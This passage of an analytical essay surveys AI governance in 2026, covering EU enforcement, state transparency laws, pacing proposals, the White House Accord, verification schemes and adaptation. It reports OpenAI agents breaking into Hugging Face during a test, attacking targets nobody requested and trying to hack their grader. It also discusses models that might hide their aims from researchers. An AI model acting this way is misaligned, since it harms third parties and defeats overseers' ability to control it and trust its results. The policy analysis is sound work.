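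Oversight of the largest models depends on what the Commission can find out. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had received incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic but had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. She also said the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Britain had only four factory inspectors in 1833, but they could enter a mill and count the children working there. An open letter from three campaigning organisations, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), says that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. It asks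 the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

### Leicht's three objections

Anton Leicht thinks better enforcement would not solve the underlying problem. In *AI Is Not A Product*, he argues that product rules leave no room to weigh a gain in one field against a harm in another. The knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor also make it helpful to a criminal, and a developer cannot easily remove one use and keep the other. Leicht expects people in each field to campaign against the harm they can see, such as fraud or lost jobs, while those who would benefit have no comparable lobby. He cites the AI Act as an example of the result, because it can subject one system to general-purpose, risk-based and sector rules at once.

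Product law can make some trade-offs between benefits and harms. Drug regulators approve chemotherapy with side effects they would never accept in a headache pill, because the drug has an intended purpose and they know which disease it treats and how ill the patients are. A general-purpose model can benefit a pupil and harm a fraud victim, and no single regulator is responsible for both.

Leicht also argues that autonomous agents make it unclear who is responsible for harm. If someone misuses a tool, the user is at fault, and if it fails in normal use, the developer is. Neither rule fits an agent that works for many people at once, follows a vague instruction or acts against everyone's wishes. He also borrows a point from the policy writer Dean Ball, who objects to holding developers liable however careful they were. Such liability makes AI safer only if developers can reduce the risk, and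 otherwise it may stop them from releasing anything.

Wang and colleagues describe a related difficulty in American product liability. The supplier of a part is usually liable only if the part was defective or the supplier had a substantial role in fitting it into the product. Courts can apply this rule to a car because the brake is still a separate object after installation. When a second company retrains a model for its own purposes, nobody can cleanly separate that company's changes from the original model.

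These are good reasons to doubt that courts can assign blame accurately, but a law can make somebody answerable without settling who caused the harm. A legislature could require whoever runs an AI agent to report any harm it does, as Britain required reports of boiler explosions. This would work only if that person knew what the agent had done.

The remaining objection is that reviewing products one at a time can miss their cumulative effects. Leicht's example is the debate over whether smartphones have damaged teenagers' mental health. If they have, no single phone or app was responsible, and an official who examined each one before release would probably have approved them all. AI companions could similarly change how people form friendships without any one product failing a test.

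He therefore wants governments to regulate inputs, meaning the companies that build AI, the computing power they use and control of the models. He favours transparency rules for developers, private auditing, wider ownership of the profits, and work on keeping AI systems under control. He would accept some scams and job losses that stricter product rules might prevent.

Regulating inputs answers his first two objections better than the third. A developer's safety report would not show what years of conversation with AI companions had done to teenagers. A government would have to study the teenagers, then decide what to do about products that were each harmless alone. Computing power is also an input, and a rule based on it becomes less effective over time, as the table shows.

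### Regulating by use

Wang and colleagues agree that a general-purpose model is a poor thing to regulate, but they draw the opposite conclusion to Leicht's. They want most rules to apply to uses and consequences. A ban on discrimination in hiring, for example, applies whether an employer uses a language model, an older program or no software at all. It also does not go out of date when developers change their methods.

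They support this with a more critical account of the crop rules that Kim admires. European law specifically regulated crops that scientists had altered with recombinant DNA, a method of inserting or rearranging genes. Seed producers then used radiation and chemicals, which cause random mutations, to produce similar crops without the same regulation. Some of these crops may carry equal or greater risks. A compute threshold gives AI developers a similar incentive to work around it. It can also cover a harmless climate model that needs a lot of computation while missing a program that spreads false news but needs little.

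Wang and colleagues would still allow technical thresholds as a last resort, under three conditions. Regulating the use must be impractical, the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the rule's benefits must exceed its harms. Help with biological weapons might qualify, because punishing the user after an attack would be too late. Even then, they want governments to consider every step leading to the harm, since an attacker would also need materials and a laboratory, which may be easier to control.

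Regulating AI by use makes sense for hiring and lending, which have customers, records and existing laws. It helps less with an agent that escapes during a test, because nobody has put the agent to use yet. Existing law forbids breaking into a computer, as the escaped agent does, but hacking offences generally require a person who intended the break-in.

### Certifying models like aircraft

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay Amodei published in June 2026, proposed a stronger version of the product view. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold, and the government could block or reverse its release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. Amodei based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Anthropic published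 draft legislation with the essay and promised to spend substantial sums promoting it.

Amodei explains the change of position through Collingridge's dilemma. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and an early law might have imposed useless paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which would produce the evidence for stricter rules later. He thinks the hacking abilities of recent models have supplied that evidence. This approach is close to Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct, but it works only if legislators act on the evidence before the technology becomes entrenched.

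Limiting the tests to four dangers partly answers the complaint that nobody knows what to test a general-purpose model for. But users keep finding new ways to prompt a model and connect it to other software, whereas an aircraft examiner knows how high and fast a plane will fly, and the manufacturer cannot change the design without further approval. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of safety than an aircraft's certificate, though a failed test can still justify blocking a release.

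The power to block a model's deployment would come too late to prevent an accident during testing. Amodei also includes security standards and prompt reporting of incidents, which could apply earlier. As the head of a leading developer, he has an interest in how strict the tests are, since a large company can afford them more easily than a small rival. He acknowledges that the most powerful systems may eventually resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need stricter control.

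### Rules aimed at the company

Three American states regulate the developer instead of approving each model. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Amodei groups them with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests, and to report serious incidents. The table compares the California and New York laws with the European rules for upper-tier models.

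| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Yearly revenue needed for the main duties | None | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

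A law aimed at the company can apply before anything is sold. SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally, as Pistillo notes, while the European Act leaves it uncertain whether it requires this. It is also simpler to identify a company than to decide whether a retrained model is still the same product.

California's law, SB 53, is weaker in other respects. Each developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for breaking the promises it chose to make. A company with $10 billion in yearly turnover could be fined up to $300 million under the European law, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Californian law also counts loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. An agent that escaped from a test and only stole data might not qualify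 under that heading.

The company approach also depends on a compute threshold, because the state laws use one to decide which developers they cover. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after about two years a developer could match a model at the threshold in California's SB 53 with a tenth of the compute. A start-up with $30 million in revenue could then build a model that capable without coming under the law, but a large company that had trained one model above the threshold would still be covered and have to publish its safety framework.

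## The attempts of 2026 to pace frontier AI

Pacing frontier AI means deliberately slowing or timing its development across several developers so that safety research and public decisions can catch up. Neither California's law nor New York's limits how fast AI developers can build more capable models. Pacing can work as a steering tool only if someone can set the pace and the whole field slows down in response. In 2026 two leading companies held back parts of their own work, but by early December no government or industry body had a way to hold back the whole field.

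### A dropped pledge and a call for new tools

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it writes for itself. It had promised to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough, even if its rivals carried on. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a critic's list of the company's failings, which includes this change and deals for $500 billion worth of computing power. The change matched the opinion of Amodei, who had written in January that even slowing the technology substantially was untenable.

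By July many people inside the companies wanted a way to slow down together. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. The signatories described intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, which is the mechanism Dafoe describes, here reported by people who work under it. They wrote that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace the whole frontier. The policy analysts Fist and Khan report that the letter later passed 1,300 signatures and that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it.

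In the same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Anthropic's models had been involved in similar but less severe incidents.

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave this attack as one of his reasons for wanting AI companies to slow down. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally out of control, could take over computers across the whole internet. His other reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

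Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first of these steps. Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that even an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk.

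Rival executives supported him, though they did not all mean the same thing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit evaluators too. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that he also said OpenAI now prepared a "safety case" before any large reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) that it expected to make a model much more capable. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model would do little to prevent an escape like the one in July, which happened during a test.

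OpenAI went further that September and paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The company wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins". Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

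The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, especially for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking. An internal team would check that these controls work, an external auditor would assess them independently, and a board committee would receive the reports. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the document is voluntary, sets no penalties, names no auditors and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance.

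Officials met the companies again on 3 December and announced deadlines, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards, and its board committee is to meet to review compliance.

A company could meet every one of these dates without slowing down, because the Accord limits neither computing power nor capability. The Accord is mainly useful for pacing because auditors who already know a company's systems could later check whether it was keeping to a limit. But their independence is doubtful because the company hires them. The American steamboat inspectors of 1838 had the same problem because boat owners paid their fees.

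In July 2023 President Joe Biden's administration obtained voluntary pledges from AI companies on safety testing and transparency, and more companies joined later. After Trump won the 2024 election, the news site FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only some said explicitly that they would. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* (2024) describes real progress on testing and security and less on public reporting, but it was unclear how much of this progress the pledges had caused. The Accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), does leave room for binding rules, allowing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

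### The proposals of November

On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan that went beyond the Accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

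Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model to help build more powerful ones, so that researchers can study it. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, along with risk assessments before training, independent tests, embedded evaluators, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Under such a law, regulators could block training as well as release.

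OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, it would have to show that it could still monitor what its model was doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for shared measures of this kind eight days earlier, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

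### What a delay is worth

The value of a delay depends on how fast the technology is improving. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time from Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic were close to four months.

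If task length doubles every D months, a delay of d months holds back growth by a factor of

2^(d/D).

With a doubling time of four months, a year's delay postpones three doublings, or an eightfold increase. Suppose models can now complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, or two working days. A year later, they would complete tasks that take 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. The table gives the factor for other delays. A doubling time of seven months is roughly METR's estimate for the longer period from 2019 to 2025.

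| Length of delay | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 6 weeks | 1.38 | 1.27 | 1.15 |
| 90 days | 1.98 | 1.67 | 1.34 |
| 1 year | 16 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 2 years | 256 | 64 | 10.8 |

Being able to do tasks eight times as long does not make a model eight times as dangerous. The formula also assumes steady growth, and if AI increasingly speeds up AI research, the same delay would hold back more progress. In July, METR (2026) published a note by two of its researchers, who had worked with seven other economists on simple models of this feedback to learn whether to expect an acceleration.

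Anthropic's one-time delay of six weeks makes each later model six weeks late, but progress from one model to the next is as fast as before. A waiting period between generations would slow progress for as long as it applied, which is closer to what Polanyi meant when he argued for slowing a change that nobody could stop. Suppose each generation doubles the length of task that models can complete and takes four months to build, and a new model has to wait three months before it can help build the next. If all work stopped during the wait, the doubling time would rise to seven months, and task length would grow 3.3-fold in a year instead of eightfold. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working, but it would grow as companies relied more on their newest model.

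### One company's pause and the field's pace

A company that pauses alone can delay the frontier only by the length of its lead. Amodei puts the gap between leading American companies at a few months, and between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. If the leader is three months ahead and stops for a year, its nearest rival catches up after three months and keeps going. The frontier is then delayed by three months instead of twelve, a factor of 1.7 instead of 8. If every American company stopped for a year and Chinese developers kept their present speed, the factor would be between 2.8 and 8.

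The pauses of 2026 showed that a leading company can slow down without a law. Anthropic delayed its training while preparing to go public, when it had good reason to look fast. It had already dropped its pledge to pause, so the written promise was evidently not essential.

Each company chose when to pause, what the pause would cover and what to tell the public. Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models but kept smaller research projects going, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. On 9 November, the month training would have begun, Anthropic announced two improved models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

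No agreement required anyone else to stop. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article openly hostile to Amodei's plan. OpenAI complained that it had made its decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, described what would have been needed. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would stop training and releasing it and notify the other developers, who would pause work on similar models until somebody had analysed the danger and put safeguards in place. OpenAI and Anthropic carried out the part of this scheme that a company can do alone. Alaga and Schuett thought developers might join voluntarily under public pressure, sign a collective agreement, share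 an auditor who could tell them all to stop, or be required to take part by law. They also warned that competitors who agree to hold back products may violate antitrust law. Amodei says that, for this reason, some useful kinds of coordination will need government support, while Altman thinks companies can begin without an antitrust exemption.

Nobody could have measured the effect of the autumn's pauses on the field's speed. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a six-week delay leaves it about 21 per cent shorter than it would have been. When METR corrected its method in March, its estimates for recent models changed by up to 20 per cent.

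### The parts of a working limit

A pacing rule needs a quantity to limit, a way to measure it, someone to check the measurement, and a consequence for breaking the rule. The table compares the Accord with three proposals. One is Plan A, a scenario published in 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| | White House Accord | Amodei's outline for a law | OpenAI's proposal | Plan A |
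|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity limited | None | Use of new models in AI research, and progress past safety thresholds | Capability | Computing power, and the speed of AI research |
| Measure | None for speed | Days of waiting, and test results | Perplexity and other tests | Chips in declared data centres |
| Who checks | Auditors the company hires | Embedded evaluators, agencies and licensed testers | Not specified | Each country checks the others |
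| On a breach | Nothing | Regulators can block training or release | Not specified | Countries destroy data centres built since the deal |

Computing power is the easiest of these quantities to count, but a limit on it would weaken over time, like the AI Act's threshold. Kokotajlo also suggests limiting how companies divide their computing power. A rule might require them to use 80 per cent of it to serve customers and leave 20 per cent for research. Inspectors would then have to distinguish research from ordinary use, which is harder than counting chips.

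Automated research is closer to the danger that worries Amodei, but no outsider can observe it directly. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" about 26 per cent of its research and development work, meaning that it completes a complex task from a simple instruction under human supervision. According to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, a version of Claude rated the work using another AI company's scoring system, and people then checked the results. The figure is useful as voluntary disclosure, but if a law set a limit of 30 per cent, Goodhart's law would apply, because the company would have a reason to count its tasks differently.

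OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, records how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. If that probability rises to one half, perplexity falls to 2. Developers can calculate perplexity during training, before they know what a model can do in practice. To compare different companies' models, however, examiners would have to test them all on the same text, keep that text out of the training data, and allow for differences in how models divide words. Like training compute, perplexity does not measure what a system gains from better tools or more computing time to produce an answer. OpenAI itself wants other tests used alongside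 it.

Task length would be easier for the public to understand, but METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks. The best models had reached that level by the spring of 2026.

### Who could check

Embedded evaluators work inside a company, where they can look at records, attend meetings and question staff. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators, but thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them an employee's full access, to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that audits will have much effect unless a law specifies the consequences for a company that does badly.

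Checking between countries is harder, because each side fears that inspectors will steal its secrets. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, begins by turning general aims into claims that somebody can check. For example, it is possible to check a statement that no training run in a particular building exceeded a certain number of operations, but not a promise to develop AI carefully.

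Shih and colleagues group verification methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure. Oversight could include inspectors with access to staff and records. A mathematical proof might let a developer demonstrate a fact about a training run without revealing the model, and infrastructure could include monitoring equipment in data centres. The researchers say the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will require more research and testing. In December 2026, no finished system for enforcing a verified limit was available for governments to buy.

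Kokotajlo is more confident. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he says that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare. He estimates that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site.

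The undeclared 1 per cent could still matter, because it would be 100,000 of every 10 million chips. Kokotajlo answers that a secret project with smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects. That would keep other countries from being overtaken, but a slow project can still reach a dangerous capability eventually. Plan A would help it do so, because companies would have to publish almost everything about how they train their models.

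### Plan A and the cost of a breakdown

Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree to ban runaway self-improvement and verify each other's compliance. Other countries with large AI programmes or important chip factories would join later. Each government would regulate its own companies. AI would keep improving until the mid-2030s, when the countries would pause at systems that outperform top human experts. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040. Governments would limit economic growth to one doubling a year by capping computing power and letting companies trade permits.

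A breakdown of such a deal could be worse than never having signed it. Companies would go on building data centres while it held, and Kokotajlo expects that a renewed race might have ten or even a hundred times more computing power. If the step from the agreed level to a dangerous one would take 20 months with today's computing power, and research speeds up in proportion to that power, the step would take two months with ten times as much. The countries would have postponed the danger for years but would have far less time to react when it came.

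Plan A therefore requires that, if the deal collapses, countries destroy the data centres built since it began. This would in theory restore the earlier situation, but the threat would be hard to carry out. In the same scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37 and AI does most of the rest, so a government would have to shut down much of its own economy to enforce the agreement. This lock-in would grow stronger every year the deal lasted.

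Kokotajlo and his colleagues give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent.

### Rivals and governments

The most common objection to pacing is that China would overtake the United States. Amodei accepts this concern and, besides export controls on chips, wants to prevent the theft of models and stop rivals from training their own systems on the outputs of American ones, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thinks these measures would preserve enough of a lead for American companies to proceed carefully. Kokotajlo adds that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China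 to match it.

However, the protective measures make agreement harder. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. China would have to accept inspections from a country that was also denying it chips. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, under which it faced a similar imbalance.

Kokotajlo thinks governments have a stronger reason for restraint than they did with nuclear weapons, because an AI system may turn on the country that builds it. In the earlier example of a secret weapon, a government gained 10 by cheating, and the agreement held only if the chance of discovery was above one quarter. If that government also expected to lose 5 through accidents with its own AI system, a chance above one eighth would be enough. Inspections could then be less thorough, provided both governments believed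 in the danger.

In September the two countries took a small step by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to continue talking about advanced AI. A hotline can prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it does not let either side count the other's chips or enter its laboratories.

The Trump administration is a more immediate obstacle, since any enforceable American limit needs either its support or enough votes in Congress to override a veto. In June Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government early access to advanced models. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days before publication, but Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the final version reduced this to about a month. The administration accepts early access and audits, which could supply information for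 a later limit, but it has not accepted a limit.

### Concentrated power and the length of a pause

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but does not discuss how to control the officials who would have the power to stop the most capable systems. He also expects large developers to help write rules that only they can afford to follow.

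Plan A would reduce the leading companies' power by making research public and letting other firms and countries catch up while the leaders wait, but this would give inspectors more developers to watch. Anthropic is doing the opposite during its delay. It has built restricted computing clusters and plans to move more research into them to keep outsiders from stealing its methods. Its approach makes sense if pacing depends on keeping a lead, which Plan A would give up in exchange for a verified agreement.

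Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Kokotajlo does not want a permanent ban, but he doubts that human researchers alone could learn to control superintelligence even in a decade. He worries about failures that testing can't reveal, because a capable system might hide its aims until it no longer needed to. Amodei's extra year or two would help least if models can conceal their faults from the researchers studying them.

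Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Better verification could make such a pause feasible, but it would not persuade anyone who thinks the cures and wealth AI may bring are worth more than the extra safety.

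## Proposals to prepare society instead of steering AI

Adaptation means changing society so that it copes better with a technology, without changing the technology itself. One country, city or hospital can start on it alone, whereas every pacing proposal needs somebody who can slow AI developers down. A government that takes AI's course as given still has to decide how to support people who lose work, how to learn about accidents and how to protect power grids.

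### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for this approach is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect its effects to be large but to take decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product, and the slower work of adopting the product and reorganising around it. A laboratory can speed up invention, but a hospital still has to test the product, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

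Access to AI also doesn't guarantee use. In their 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. About 12 per cent of doctors in an American survey asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, but better models alone would not refute the argument, which is about what has to happen after a model improves.

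Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism and think that people and institutions shape what AI does to society. But they agree with the passage view that nobody can specify the end state. They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but would have tried in vain to predict computers. Someone who thinks AI is unstoppable could therefore follow much of their advice, such as watching for harm, correcting mistakes quickly and building defences that help whatever happens. The two camps would disagree about how eagerly to spread the technology. In his World Bank slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan recommends "Improve resilience, promote diffusion".

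*AI as Normal Technology* also proposes that governments treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. According to a 2025 summary of the paper by Austin ML Journal Club, a reading group, its argument is that insurers have accident records, but there is no sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. The paper recommends funding research on how harm happens once people use AI, and systems to monitor it.

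Such research can be worth funding even if nobody trusts the probabilities. Suppose a $3 billion defence would prevent a $10 billion harm that has probability p. Without a study, the government can accept the risk, at an expected cost of $10p billion, or buy the defence for $3 billion. If a study first showed whether the harm was coming, the government would buy the defence only when needed, at an expected cost of $3p billion. A $200 million study is therefore worthwhile for any p between about 3 and 93 per cent. Ministers who disagree widely about the danger could agree to fund it, provided it gave a clear answer before the harm arrived.

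### The case against drastic intervention

Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as an alternative to restricting what companies release. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they call a restriction more extraordinary the more it rests on harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who would not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A restriction with all three features needs the strongest justification.

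They object on practical grounds to nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of most people's hands. They argue that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, and that models anyone can download trail the best ones by only months. A government trying to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict those models, then access to commercial ones. If someone found a much cheaper way to train a model, the policy would fail suddenly, and a country that had relied on it would have few other defences.

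Kapoor and Narayanan accept some restrictions. They consider export controls on chips modest, and think that testing models before release could give defenders time. They therefore disagree with supporters of pacing partly about how valuable a delay of a few months is, and they want governments to use any such delay to build resilience.

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the essay in reply to Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI is affecting jobs slowly but thinks its dangers are abnormal, because models develop abilities that their makers did not expect. A criminal can use a new ability without reorganising a company first. Kapoor and Narayanan agree, so their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, not on slow adoption. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects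 would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies, though its author thinks Kapoor and Narayanan's policies may be right anyway.

The 2025 guide claims that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so the speed of development matters less. The events of 2026 weaken this claim in particular, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The guide also concedes that its thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself, which Amodei says is now happening. The case for resilience is less affected, because stronger defences at Hugging Face would have helped whether or not the attacking model had been released.

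A related school treats AI as a way of organising knowledge. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models, like writing, let people draw on information that others have accumulated. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) expect futures that are messier and more varied than the usual extremes. If they are right, adapting to AI largely means building institutions around it, which can be slow. England got its first printing press in 1476 but no copyright statute until 1710.

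### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for preparing society. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation will matter more as the number of developers grows, because governments will find it harder to control what each one builds. They describe three ways to adapt: avoidance makes harmful use less likely, defence stops that use from causing harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

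Proposals to prepare society for AI include cyberattacks among their examples. A ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a hospital's records until it pays them, shows three ways to limit the harm. A government can discourage such attacks by prosecuting the criminals or banning ransom payments. The hospital can defend itself by repairing faults in its software. If an attack still succeeds, staff can restore the records from a backup and send urgent patients elsewhere.

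In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, which cancelled about 19,000 appointments, according to the official estimate. Microsoft had released a patch for the vulnerability 59 days earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Similarly, if an AI company holds back a model for two months so that defenders can prepare, the delay protects only those who use the time to do so.

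The three kinds of measure multiply one another's effects:

expected loss = attempts × share that succeed × loss from each success.

Suppose criminals attack hospitals 100 times a year, 10 per cent of attacks succeed, and each success causes $10 million of damage. The expected annual loss is $100 million. If prosecutions cut attempts by a fifth, repairs halve the success rate and backups reduce the damage per success to $6 million, the expected loss falls to $24 million. If AI then tripled the number of attempts, the loss would rise to $72 million, still less than before these measures. A tenfold increase would raise it to $240 million.

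The measures also require different amounts of foresight. Prosecutors need to know who might attack, and engineers need to know which fault to repair. Remedies usually require the least prediction. A backup, for example, helps against ransomware, fire and flood. But remedies cannot undo some harms, such as deaths in a pandemic. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want societies to repeat a cycle of assessing risks, developing responses and putting them into practice.

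### Income support and retraining

A government can support people's incomes without knowing which technology reduced them, but it has to know whose income has fallen. In March 2020 the US Congress approved payments of up to $1,200 per adult, and the first reached bank accounts within three weeks because the tax authority already had many people's details. In Chen's model, a new transfer programme takes one to three years, although a single payment is easier to arrange than a permanent one. The Census Bureau's poverty measure that counts such payments fell from 11.8 per cent in 2019 to 9.1 per cent in 2020, despite mass unemployment.

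That evidence comes from a temporary shock, when people expected their jobs to return. If work were lost permanently, payments would have to continue, and a tax base would be needed to fund them. The harm may also extend beyond poverty. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how people could gradually lose control of society, starting with workers who can no longer earn enough to live on.

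Retraining requires much more foresight, because somebody has to predict which skills employers will want when the course ends. The American programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition has produced mixed results. A 2012 evaluation for the Department of Labor found that participants still earned less than similar workers four years later. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compared applicants whose cases happened to go to stricter or more lenient officials, and found that those who got into the programme earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but that their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade. Retraining can therefore help people through a bad period even if it does not give them lasting skills.

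### Incident reporting

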